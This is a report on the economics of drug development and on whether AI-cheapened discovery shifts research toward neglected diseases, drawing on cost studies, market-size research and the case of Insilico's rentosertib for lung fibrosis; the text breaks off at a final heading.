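# Who captures the benefits when AI makes scientific discovery cheaper: evidence from medicines for neglected diseases

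## How a discovery becomes a medicine, and who is paid along the way

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine people can take. It begins with discovery, the search for a compound worth testing, and continues through safety tests, human trials, approval by a regulator, manufacture and sale. The process usually takes more than ten years, and most attempts fail. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to make discovery faster and cheaper, but who benefits is much less clear. Some diseases draw little commercial research because most of their patients, or the health systems that treat them, cannot pay much. Cheaper discovery might make research on these neglected diseases affordable, or it might just increase profits on medicines that companies would have made anyway. The outcome depends largely on the stages after discovery, known as the downstream stages, and on who pays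 for them.

### From target to patient

To develop a pill against a bacterial infection, researchers first pick a target, usually a protein that the bacterium needs to survive. They screen large collections of compounds for ones that block it, then alter the best of these until one is potent, apparently safe and practical to make. Discovery ends when they name that compound the candidate. Discovery takes three to five years on average, according to Duke University figures that ITEdgeNews.Africa reported.

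Public money pays for much of the underlying science. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* puts average spending by the US National Institutes of Health at $1.44 billion for each first drug against a new target, including basic research on the target and trials of failed compounds. Private money then funds the later stages. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* (2025) reports that venture capitalists invested about $24 billion in pharmaceuticals in 2024, and the industry itself invested well over $100 billion.

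Researchers next test the candidate's safety in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials test which doses a few dozen people can tolerate. Phase 2 trials, in a few hundred patients, provide initial evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

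In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) used FDA records for 2000 to 2018 and thousands of negotiated trial contracts to estimate the cost of each stage. The table gives their averages in 2018 dollars for every stage after discovery. The discovery cost is an estimate for tuberculosis drugs from a review by Vieira (2020), and the discovery pass rate is from Paul and colleagues, as cited in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*.

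| Stage | Typical length | Cost | Chance of passing | Usual payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3–5 years | $40–125 million per approved drug, failures included | 51% | Public grants, then companies and investors |
| Safety testing | 2.6 years | $12 million per candidate | 68% | Companies and investors |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $7 million | 60% | Companies and investors |
| Phase 2 | 2.8 years | $21 million | 36% | Companies and investors |
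| Phase 3 | 3.2 years | $89 million | 66% | Mostly larger companies |
| FDA review | 1.4 years | $3 million | 88% | The applicant |
| Studies after approval | 3.1 years | $41 million | n/a | The seller |

For neglected diseases, governments and charities often stand in for the companies and investors.

The phases overlap, so the path from first safety test to approval takes about ten years. Multiplying the pass rates shows that 8.5 percent of the candidates that enter safety testing become approved drugs. From Phase 1 onward, the figure is 12.5 percent, close to the 13.8 percent that Wong, Siah and Lo found in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* and somewhat above the 9.6 and 10.4 percent of earlier studies. The FDA's public guide implies a lower success rate. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which repeats the guide's figures, only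 25 to 30 percent of drugs get past Phase 3. At that rate, six or seven percent would pass all three phases, which is hard to reconcile with the published studies.

Our pill still needs a factory and a buyer. Making pills is cheap. British hospitals pay about £30 a month for typical off-patent tablets, compared with about £329 for copies of biologic drugs, which manufacturers grow in living cells. Making vaccines can require a large investment. Vieira cites an estimate that trials of Merck's rotavirus vaccine cost $137 million to $206 million, and that manufacturing investment could have raised the total to $539 million. The buyer may be a patient, an insurer, a national health service or, in the poorest countries, a foreign donor.

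### What a new drug costs, and how much of that is discovery

Published estimates of the cost of developing one new drug range from $43 million to $4.2 billion in Vieira's review. Much of the difference comes from two accounting choices.

Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate depends on both choices. The cash spent on one successful drug averages $173 million. To account for failures, they divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. Safety testing costs $12 million per candidate, and 8.5 percent of candidates succeed, so the cost per approved drug is about $139 million. Across all stages, the total rises to $516 million. The second choice concerns the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. They use a rate of 11 percent a year, which counts a dollar spent ten years before approval as about three and raises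 the total to $879 million.

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates from company accounts that drugs approved in 2019 cost a mean of $1.31 billion and a median of $708 million to develop. Two unusually expensive drugs out of 38 account for a quarter of the mean, so the median is probably the better guide to the cost of an ordinary drug. The assumed cost of capital has a fairly modest effect, with the median rising from $642 million at 6 percent to $809 million at 11 percent.

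The best-known estimate, by DiMasi and colleagues in 2016, is far higher at $2.56 billion. It rests on confidential figures from ten companies, which outsiders cannot check. Costs are much lower at the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a product development partnership (PDP), which is a non-profit that uses donor money to run a portfolio of projects with outside laboratories and companies. According to Vieira, DNDi estimates that a new drug costs it €60 million to €190 million, including failures. DNDi leaves out the cost of capital and the work its industry partners donate, so the gap between its costs and those of companies is smaller than it looks. Costs also vary by type of disease. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate $379 million for anti-infective drugs with everything included, less than half the general average, though an older study by DiMasi's group found that trials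 of these drugs cost slightly more than most.

Discovery's share of the cost is harder to pin down, because most studies combine part of it with animal testing and omit the earliest work. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that all work before human trials makes up 7 percent of the cash spent on a successful drug, 27 percent when spending on failures is included, and 40 percent when the cost of capital is added. The share rises because early spending covers many candidates that fail, and investors wait longest for a return on it. These percentages are uncertain because Sertkaya and colleagues had no direct data on spending before human trials. They assumed it was 44.6 percent of clinical spending, a ratio taken from DiMasi's survey, which is partly why the two studies agree.

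Vieira's review includes two estimates of how much of a drug's research and development cost goes to discovery. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that companies spent 7 percent of their research budgets on choosing targets and 22 percent on finding and refining compounds, or 29 percent together. The Global Alliance for TB Drug Development, a non-profit, estimated that a tuberculosis drug costs $115 million to $240 million to develop, of which discovery takes $40 million to $125 million, or between a third and a half. About 30 percent seems a fair general figure, with a higher share where trials are cheap.

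So even if discovery were free, most of the cost of developing a drug would remain. Better candidates could be worth more than cheaper ones. Based on averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, halving the cost of everything before human trials would save about $70 million per approved drug, excluding the cost of capital. Raising the Phase 2 pass rate from 36 to 50 percent would save about $84 million, because each approval would require fewer candidates.

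### Neglected diseases, rare diseases and patents

A disease can be neglected even if it is common. Intestinal worms infect more than a billion people, nearly all of them poor, and few companies look for new treatments. Cystic fibrosis, a rare inherited disease of the lungs and digestion, is profitable to treat because many patients live in countries whose insurers and health services pay high prices.

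Trial costs do not explain the difference. A trial of a worm treatment in 480 Tanzanian children cost about $100,000, according to Vieira, although a full development programme would cost far more. Drugs for rare diseases are also relatively cheap to test. In one comparison in the same review, their clinical costs were $242 million per new compound, against $489 million for other drugs. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) notes that the United States, Japan and the European Union also support rare-disease drugs with faster review and guaranteed periods without competition.

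The main difference is revenue, which drugs earn through patents. A patent lets its holder keep competitors out for 20 years. Much of that time passes before the drug is approved, but *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers* (Woods, Fox and colleagues, 2021) cites a European average of 13 years of protection after approval, including extensions. Without competitors, the holder can charge as much as buyers will pay, which may be many times the cost of production. *Value appropriation in hepatitis C* (Lindgren, Löfvendahl and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that HIV drugs cost about 15 percent of their sales value to make, based on how far prices fell once patents expired.

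Companies defend the high prices as the only way to pay for research. The evidence on how much money they need is mixed. In Vieira's review, cancer drugs had brought in a median of $14.50 in sales for every dollar of research cost by 2017, but the consultancy Deloitte put the return on research at the 12 largest companies at 1.8 percent in 2019. The cancer figure counts sales rather than profit and covers drugs that reached the market in a very lucrative field, while Deloitte's covers whole portfolios.

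A company's incentive to develop a drug depends on how much revenue it expects. Suppose one drug treats a million people a year and earns $10 on each. Over 13 years of protection from competition, it brings in $130 million, less than the $379 million average cost of developing an anti-infective. Another drug treats 10,000 people a year and earns $30,000 on each, bringing in $3.9 billion over the same period. Cutting the cost of discovery by $100 million would still leave the first drug unprofitable, while the second would be profitable without the cut.

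### Ways to pay for what the market leaves out

Governments and charities can close the gap with push or pull funding. Push funding, such as a grant for a Phase 2 trial, pays for research while it goes on, whatever the result. Pull funding is money promised in advance and paid only if a product appears or somebody buys it.

Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that an average anti-infective costs $251 million to develop, including the cost of failures. A push funder who paid the bills as they arrived would spend about that much. A company working towards a pull payment must raise the money years in advance and reward its investors for waiting, so the payment has to be worth about $379 million on the day of approval. In exchange, the pull funder pays nothing if a project fails. Push funders carry that risk themselves, and they may keep a weak project going for too long. But small laboratories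 and non-profits often cannot start without push money, because nobody will lend them the cost of a Phase 3 trial against a distant prize.

A priority review voucher is a form of pull funding that costs the government little cash. Under a 2007 US law, a company that wins approval for a drug against a listed tropical disease receives the right to a faster FDA review of another drug. The company can use the voucher to get a profitable product on sale months sooner, or sell the voucher to another company. The reward therefore depends little on how many patients the tropical drug reaches, which is the main complaint against the scheme. The Duke researchers want Europe to create its own voucher.

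Voluntary licences apply after a drug exists. The patent holder allows other firms to make it, usually for sale in a listed set of countries. Competition among those firms can push the price down towards the cost of production, while the patent holder keeps its high prices elsewhere. The patent holder gives up little revenue if the listed countries would never have paid much. The list may exclude middle-income countries with many poor patients.

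### Capture: dividing the benefit

Capture is the share of a product's total benefit that one party keeps, as health, lower spending or profit. Suppose our imaginary pill treats a million people a year. Each patient gains health worth $100 and saves the health ministry $20 in hospital care, and each course costs $10 to make. After manufacturing costs, the total benefit is $110 million a year. The ministry pays $50 a course while the pill is under patent and $10 afterwards, and gives it to patients for free.

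| Party | Under patent | After patent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (health) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Ministry (hospital savings minus price) | –$30 million | $10 million |
| Maker (price minus production) | $40 million | $0 |
| Total | $110 million | $110 million |

Under patent, patients capture 91 percent of the benefit and the maker 36 percent, while the ministry loses the equivalent of 27 percent. The maker still has to recover its research costs from its $40 million. If a donor had paid for the trials, the grant would belong in the table as the donor's loss. As long as everyone gets the pill, changing the price only shifts money between the ministry and the maker. If the ministry can afford only half the courses at $50 each, $55 million of benefit is lost. In poor countries, this loss is usually a bigger worry than how the benefit is divided.

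Lindgren and colleagues did the same calculation for real drugs, the hepatitis C treatments that cure more than 90 percent of patients. They used records of everyone treated in Stockholm from 2014 to 2019 and modelled how those patients would have fared on older drugs. They valued each quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health, at €80,000. Patients' better health made up 69 percent of the benefit, savings in care 6 percent and less lost work 10 percent. The drugs' makers received the remaining 15 percent. Their share fell from 46 percent in 2014 to 0.4 percent in 2019, while the patents were still in force. Rival drugs had arrived, and Swedish payers negotiated the cost down from about €63,000 a patient to about €5,200. The national government had paid much of the cost in the expensive early years, starting with a grant of about €150 million.

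Woods and colleagues count differently and get a much less favourable answer. When a health service spends money on a new drug, it cannot spend that money on other patients. They estimate that every £15,000 spent this way in England would have bought one QALY elsewhere. They imagine a drug that gives each patient half a QALY and has a ten-year patent. At £7,500 a patient, the health lost elsewhere exactly cancels the gain until the patent ends. Over the long run, patients capture 70 percent of the benefit and the maker 30 percent. At £15,000 a patient, patients capture 40 percent and the maker 60 percent. In 12 real British decisions, the makers captured 51 percent of the benefit overall. In seven of them, the makers' share exceeded 100 percent, which means buying the drug left the population less healthy.

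The two studies' results differ largely because they use different values for health. When Woods and colleagues value a QALY at £60,000 instead, the makers' share across the 12 drugs drops to between 1 and 65 percent. The stricter method seems right for a poor country. Its health budget is small and still has cheap ways to save lives, so each dollar it overpays for a patented drug means losing more health than it would in Sweden.

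## When cheaper discovery changes which diseases are studied

A drug produces benefits to share only if somebody develops it. A company decides whether to do so by weighing what the drug might earn, how likely it is to reach the market and how much it costs to get there. Cheaper discovery lowers only part of that cost.

### The revenue a project needs

A simple model of the decision has five quantities. The chance that a candidate wins approval is p, and R is the revenue it would then earn, after the cost of making each dose. F is the fixed cost of manufacture, such as a factory, which the company pays only if the product succeeds. D is the cost of discovering one candidate. C is the average cost of trials per candidate, including candidates that fail early. All the amounts are present values, which allow for the cost of capital. The company goes ahead if

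p(R − F) > D + C

or, put as the revenue it needs, if R > F + (D + C)/p. Dividing by p charges each success with the cost of the failures.

Suppose D is $20 million, C is $60 million, p is 0.1 and F is $100 million. Discovery and trials then cost $800 million per approval, and the product must earn $900 million. The inputs are invented, but the $800 million is close to Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate of $879 million per approved drug.

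If AI cuts D fiftyfold, the upper end of the Duke estimate that ITEdgeNews.Africa reported, D falls to $400,000 and the required revenue to $704 million. A drug that would earn $800 million becomes worth developing, but one that would earn $600 million does not, because even free discovery would lower the required revenue only to $700 million. Doubling p lowers it further, to $500 million on its own and to $402 million together with the fiftyfold cut. This calculation holds C fixed for simplicity, but in practice a higher p would raise C, because more candidates would survive into the expensive late trials. If C rose to $90 million, the required revenue with both changes would be $552 million.

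The Duke researchers think that better-organised trial networks and shared control data could cut trial costs by 40 to 60 percent. In the example, halving the trial cost C while keeping the original discovery cost lowers the required revenue to $600 million, a larger reduction than the fiftyfold cut in discovery costs produces.

There is little evidence so far that AI can double p. The economics publication ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80 and 90 percent of those tested in Phase 1 passed, but in Phase 2 only about 40 percent did, which is the usual rate. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate from 60 to 85 percent and left the other rates unchanged, p would rise from 10 percent to about 14. If discovery were also cheap, the required revenue would be roughly $530 million.

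### Why the most profitable projects may still come first

A project must clear the threshold before anyone will take it on, but clearing it is no guarantee. A company with more good projects than it can test will start with the most profitable. An equal saving on every disease raises every project's expected profit by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

The table applies the example's costs to three drugs. The first and last have the same revenues as the two imaginary drugs in the previous section, $130 million and $3.9 billion.

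| Revenue if approved | Expected profit before | Discovery cost cut fiftyfold | Success rate doubled as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 million | –$77 million | –$57 million | –$54 million |
| $800 million | –$10 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| $3.9 billion | $300 million | $320 million | $700 million |

Cheap discovery makes the middle drug viable, but a company that can run only one set of trials still picks the $3.9 billion drug. Better candidates widen the gap in expected profit, because a higher chance of success is worth more for a drug that would earn more. Doubling that chance, p, adds $380 million to the expected profit of the most lucrative drug and $3 million to that of the least lucrative.

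The order can change if AI saves more on some diseases than on others. Discovery for a neglected disease might cost more to begin with because scientists know less about it, so AI could save more. But AI may also work less well for these diseases. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that AI needs rich data from human studies, especially small early trials, to design good candidates. Little of this data exists for diseases that have had few trials.

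If the main constraint is how many patients trials can enrol, a company should rank projects by profit per patient enrolled. A $20 million saving is worth $40,000 per patient in a programme that enrols 500 people, but only $4,000 in one that enrols 5,000, so it would move small programmes up the ranking. Many of these would be for rare diseases, whose drugs already sell at high prices, so this shift would not necessarily help the poor.

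### Funders who do not rank by profit

Donors don't need to recover their money, so they can give priority to a disease whose patients are poor. A donor in the example pays $800 million per approval, excluding manufacturing. The fiftyfold cut lowers this to $604 million, and also doubling p, the chance that a candidate succeeds, lowers it to $302 million. A $2.4 billion fund would then produce almost four approvals instead of three, or almost eight if p also doubled.

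That gain assumes the fund stays the same size. According to the Duke figures, spending on neglected disease research peaked at $4.6 billion in 2018 and had fallen to $3.9 billion by 2022. With constant funding, cheaper discovery would lead to about 32 percent more approvals. If funding fell by the same proportion as it did from 2018 to 2022, the increase would be about 12 percent.

For academics and small teams, being able to start a project at all may matter more than the average saving. Few university laboratories can raise $20 million to develop a candidate, but an ordinary research grant could cover $400,000. These researchers choose diseases because of scientific interest, local need or a funder's priorities, so cheaper discovery could produce candidates for diseases that no company would select. Trials would still cost an average of $60 million per candidate. Unless someone pays for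 them, cheaper discovery would change which diseases scientists study but do little for patients.

### How strongly revenue steers research

The ranking argument depends on companies choosing projects by expected revenue. This is hard to test because a good new drug enlarges its own market. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn therefore used a change that drug companies do not control, the ageing of the United States population. They worked out how much each age group used each category of drug, then calculated how each category's potential market changed as the population aged. As the baby boomers grew older, markets for drugs used mostly by the young shrank and markets for drugs used in middle age grew. A 1 percent increase in the size of a potential market led to roughly 4 percent more new non-generic drugs.

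The 4 percent rise in new drugs for each 1 percent rise in the potential market looks implausibly high because the potential market here reflects only the number of people of each age and their incomes. Other data suggested to Acemoglu and Linn that actual spending also rises about 4 percent for each 1 percent rise in this measure. If so, the number of new drugs grows roughly in proportion to spending.

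Their theoretical model also has a cutoff like the one above. In slightly simplified notation, the rate at which new drugs appear for a disease is

n = δkY − r

and there is no research at all where this would be negative. Y is the total income of the patients, k is the fraction of that income that becomes profit for the drug's maker, r is the interest rate and δ is the amount of innovation that a dollar of research produces. Cheaper discovery raises δ. Doubling δ halves the smallest market that attracts any research, which would bring some neglected diseases into range. The number of additional drugs is proportional to Y, however, so the largest markets gain the most. The model puts no limit on trial capacity, and the rich markets still get most of the new drugs.

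In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) found a much weaker response. A 10 percent increase in expected revenue brought only 2.3 percent more new drugs. They compared drug sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 with the number of new active ingredients launched for each class of disease. To separate demand from the effect of the drugs themselves, they looked at changes in revenue that followed from population, deaths and national income. They suggest that the response may be weak because competitors enter growing markets and reduce profit margins, or because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

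Their estimate is probably the better guide to how extra revenue affects the number of new drugs, since it uses actual sales in many countries. It implies that one additional drug takes $2.5 billion of additional revenue, far above the $900 million in the example, partly because extra spending on a class of diseases also goes to drugs that companies would have launched anyway. A funder who wants one particular product might do better to tie the money to that product, which is the idea behind the purchase guarantee for pneumococcal vaccine.

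Research on vaccines shows more directly what happens inside companies when a market grows. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examined three US policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination. The study compared these six diseases with up to 26 others that the policies did not affect.

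The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 new clinical trials a year for each disease, to a starting level of about 0.5. Approvals also rose after seven years. For each extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies spent about six cents more a year on research. Finkelstein found no increase in animal testing or patent filings, although her data on animal testing were weaker. The companies seem to have responded mainly by putting vaccines they already had, or could easily assemble, into human trials. She suggests that the response was small relative to the revenue partly because few products were ready to test. AI could ease that shortage, and the same promise of revenue might then lead to more trials.

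All three studies concern diseases with paying customers in rich countries. They provide little evidence about diseases whose drugs would earn almost nothing even after a 10 percent increase in revenue.

### Patents in poor countries

One attempt to raise that revenue used patents. In 1994 the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization required members to protect inventions, including medicines, with 20-year patents. Supporters of these rules, known as TRIPS, argued that higher profits in poor countries would attract research on the diseases common there. Rich countries had to comply almost at once and most developing countries by 2000. The least developed countries now have until 2033 to apply the rules to medicines.

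Kyle and McGahan (2011), in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*, used this timetable to test the argument. They counted new Phase 1 trials for 84 categories of disease from 1990 to 2006 and measured each disease's potential market by the number of people it killed. They compared markets with and without patents at each level of national income. Diseases that killed more people in rich countries with patents had more new trials. They found no reliable increase in trials for diseases that killed more people in poorer countries, with or without patents. Patients in those countries may be unable to pay enough to cover the cost of developing a drug, even when it is patented.

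Kyle and McGahan also tried to tell whether low revenue or high research costs kept companies from studying neglected diseases. In rich countries, trials responded about equally to deaths from neglected diseases and from other diseases. They took this as a sign that research on the two groups costs about the same, and that low revenue is the likelier obstacle. If so, using AI to make discovery cheaper would address the smaller of the two problems.

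But the result depends heavily on classing HIV as a neglected disease, even though it has many patients in rich countries and has drawn a great deal of research. Reclassifying HIV or leaving it out opened a wide gap between the two groups. High research costs could therefore still partly explain the neglect of diseases such as river blindness or leprosy.

The study also ends only six years after the main deadline for developing countries, which is short for an industry that takes a decade to develop a drug. Allowing three years for research to respond made little difference to the findings on neglected diseases. Death records from the poorest countries are patchy, and companies may have acted before the laws changed because they expected patents.

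In poorer countries without patents, research sometimes responded more strongly to neglected diseases than to others. This smaller result fits the case for donors. Kyle and McGahan think it could reflect the work of non-governmental organisations, though they did not test that explanation.

### The penalty for long trials

A company usually files for its 20-year patent when it discovers a compound, so every year in trials is a year of protection lost. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked whether this keeps companies from developing treatments that take a long time to test.

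They looked at cancer because survival times largely determine how long its trials last. A trial that must show that patients live longer has to wait for some of them to die. In one pair of prostate cancer studies, a company paid for a three-year trial in patients with advanced disease, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early disease. An 18-year trial would leave a company about two years of its patent, plus up to five that US law can restore.

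Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials between 1973 and 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, and only about 500 tested ways to prevent cancer.

Leukaemias and lymphomas help test whether early cancers have fewer trials simply because they offer fewer scientific openings. Regulators often let trials for these blood cancers use an early measure, such as blood-cell counts, in place of survival. Budish and colleagues found no drop in blood-cancer trials as survival rose, and about twice as many trials for blood cancers as for other cancers with the same survival rate. Privately funded trials fell more steeply with survival time than publicly funded ones, which suggests that long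 trials deter companies more than they deter public funders. Either patent rules or impatient managers could produce this pattern, and the study cannot separate their effects.

In the threshold model, a long trial raises C and reduces R. The evidence comes from cancer in a rich country, but the same effects should apply to a vaccine trial that has to wait for enough participants to fall ill. Faster discovery helps little here because it mostly saves time before the patent begins. A reliable early measure of whether a treatment works would help more, and would also benefit donors.

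### Testing as the scarce resource

If AI makes drug candidates plentiful, companies and donors will have to choose which ones to test. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that as the cost of producing another scientific idea approaches zero, the limit becomes the money, laboratories and people needed to check it. Computers can predict millions of crystal structures, for example, but someone still has to make the materials and measure them. Tomašev and colleagues expect fields in which computers can check the answers to advance faster than others.

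Medicine is among the slower fields. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, cite an older finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubled roughly every nine years, despite advances in computational design and automated screening. Simulations can weed out weak candidates and old patient records can suggest new candidates, but neither can replace a randomised trial. Trouble recruiting volunteers often delays trials or ends them early. AI could make recruitment harder if it produces treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to draw on.

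As a remedy, they propose a market in which AI agents and human scientists trade for scarce resources. They acknowledge that the market would need careful design to serve the public good. If access went to the highest bidder, diseases would still be ranked by profit, and neglected diseases would come last unless a donor bid on their behalf.

Good drug candidates are not always enough to attract investment. Asimov Press gives the example of osteoporosis, where researchers have strong laboratory and animal models but the cost of large, long trials still deters investors. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* notes that the number of drugs in development has doubled while US approvals have stayed at several dozen a year. A trial bottleneck could explain this pattern, but so could weaker candidates or harder diseases, and Formation Bio is a drug developer with a commercial interest in the first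 explanation. *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI*, by the consultancy Bain & Company, reports that trials have grown more than a third longer over the past decade and that more than half of trial sites say they are short of capacity.

This shortage would push neglected diseases less far down the list if trial capacity could grow. Finkelstein found no sign that companies dropped trials for other diseases to make room for their extra vaccine trials. She argued that large drug companies can raise money readily and that volunteers are fairly easy to find. But she studied the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, and the effect she measured was only a little over one extra trial a year for each disease. A large influx of AI-designed candidates would strain trial capacity much more.

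Neglected diseases may escape some of this competition. A trial of a treatment for parasitic worms in Tanzania takes no patients from a cystic fibrosis trial in Boston, although the two may compete for experienced staff, laboratories and manufacturers. A donor who pays for the Tanzanian trial might also train local staff and equip clinics that later trials could use.

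## AI-designed medicines developed for profit

Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the best-documented drugs designed with AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, is a Hong Kong-listed company that pays for research with investors' money and hopes to earn it back from sales and licences.

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) stiffens the lungs and mostly affects people over 60. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. About three million people worldwide have the disease. Two existing drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but do not reverse it.

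### Choosing the disease, the target and the molecule

Insilico had both scientific and commercial reasons to choose IPF. Its founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, studies ageing and wanted targets involved in both ageing and scarring. In Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022), chief scientist Feng Ren also cited "a large addressable market". Scarring damages kidneys and other organs too, so a drug that works in the lungs might later have more buyers.

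*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by the company's employees, describes how the company found the drug. The researchers gave its PandaOmics software data on gene activity in lung tissue from IPF patients. The software combined the data with maps of how proteins interact and with text from research papers, grant applications and trial records, then ranked genes as possible targets. The researchers limited the list to kinases, a class of proteins that pills can often block, and favoured those that were new as targets for the disease. The top-ranked kinase was TNIK.

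Other researchers had already studied TNIK as a cancer target, and earlier work had tied it to several of the signals that drive scarring. PandaOmics combined this evidence and suggested a treatment for IPF that nobody had tried. Laboratory work still had to confirm the choice. Kahn (2021), in *Startup says A.I. helped it find treatment for rare lung disease*, reported that Insilico tested 20 targets and five worked well.

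The team designed the molecule using a second program, Chemistry42, and existing crystal structures of TNIK. The researchers chose the pocket to block and set the program to produce molecules that would bind to a particular point in it and reach into a cavity behind it. The first molecules blocked TNIK at very low concentrations, but liver enzymes broke them down quickly and they barely dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing fixed these faults. According to Kahn, Insilico made nearly 50 molecules, and Zhavoronkov said a traditional company might need about 50 times as many. In mice, the chosen molecule improved lung function more than nintedanib did.

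### What the candidate cost

Insilico named its candidate in December 2020, just under 18 months after starting work. The company says this usually takes two and a half to four years. It puts its own cost at about $2.6 million, but BioCentury's *Insilico’s IPF candidate links, and tests, AI-led target and compound discovery* (2021) gives $1.8 million. The chip maker NVIDIA says in *Quicker Cures* that the work cost a tenth of the usual $400 million or more, which would put it at at least $40 million.

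Insilico compares its $2.6 million cost with a typical $430 million for work before human trials. The larger figure is plausible only as a cost per approved drug, which includes spending on failed candidates. A fairer comparison uses the Global Alliance's estimate that discovery costs $40 million to $125 million per approved tuberculosis drug. If 8.5 percent of candidates win approval, as in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, that is $3.4 million to $10.6 million per candidate. Insilico's candidate would then have cost about a quarter to three quarters less than usual. This comparison is rough because it covers different diseases, and it leaves out what Insilico spent on building its software. The company had raised about $52 million by early 2021.

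The Duke researchers' upper estimate, that AI could make discovery fifty times cheaper, goes far beyond this. Rentosertib would match that estimate only if a conventional candidate cost $130 million to find. AI has improved greatly since 2020, so newer programmes may save more, but Insilico's published averages show no dramatic acceleration. When it announced its Phase 3 trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) said it had named 31 candidates, taking 12 to 18 months on average and making 60 to 200 molecules for each programme. Regulators have cleared 13 of the 31 for human trials, and only rentosertib has reached Phase 3.

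### Before and after the first human dose

| Date | Step | Time from first human dose |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2019 | Work on the target begins | About 2 years before |
| December 2020 | Insilico names the candidate | 11 months before |
| November 2021 | Eight healthy volunteers in Australia take a tiny dose | – |
| February 2022 | Phase 1 begins | 3 months after |
| June 2023 | Phase 2a begins enrolling patients | 1 year 7 months after |
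| August 2024 | The last Phase 2a patient finishes | 2 years 9 months after |
| September 2026 | The first Phase 3 patient takes the drug | 4 years 10 months after |
| October 2029 | Main Phase 3 results expected | 7 years 11 months after |

Insilico took a little over two years to reach the first human dose and will probably take another eight or nine to reach approval. AIAIAI.FYI takes the October 2029 date from the trial registry and reports that one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts, if all goes well.

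Rentosertib's human trials have moved at an ordinary pace. The drug took 4.8 years to go from its first human dose to Phase 3, while Phases 1 and 2 together take an average of 5.1 years, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. Two of those 4.8 years fell between the end of one trial and the start of the next. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, the whole project will have taken about 11 years. With conventional discovery it might have taken 12 to 13.5 years, so AI would have shortened it by 8 to 19 percent.

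The small, short Phase 2a trial mainly tested safety. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that 71 patients at 22 sites in China received either the drug on one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Side effects were about equally common in every group. A 2026 review, *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, lists rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

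The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. The 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, the largest single dose, gained an average of 98 ml (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 186 ml). The 17 on placebo lost an average of 20 ml (95 percent confidence interval −116 to 76 ml). A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with a plausible range from about 10 ml in favour of the placebo to nearly 250 ml in favour of the drug. The measurements were also noisy, and two patients' readings differed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of the trial. The improvement justified a larger trial because the disease normally only gets worse, but it could still be due to chance.

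The Phase 3 trial should settle that by comparing rentosertib with a placebo for a year in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity, and the second is the time until the disease first progresses, according to *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

Investors are paying for these later stages. Insilico raised about $293 million when it listed its shares in December 2025, with the drug company Eli Lilly and the technology company Tencent among the main buyers. Phase 3 costs an average of $89 million, according to Sertkaya and colleagues, which is more than 30 times what Insilico says it spent on finding the drug.

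Rentosertib has no price yet, so nobody can calculate how patients, health services and Insilico would divide the benefit. Competition from nintedanib and pirfenidone will affect the split. Both are losing patent protection, and an expert told Drug Discovery News that their lower prices would make them hard to displace. If rentosertib only slows the disease, Insilico will struggle to charge much more than generic manufacturers do, but it could charge far more for a drug that restored lost lung capacity.

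### Forecasts and trial records

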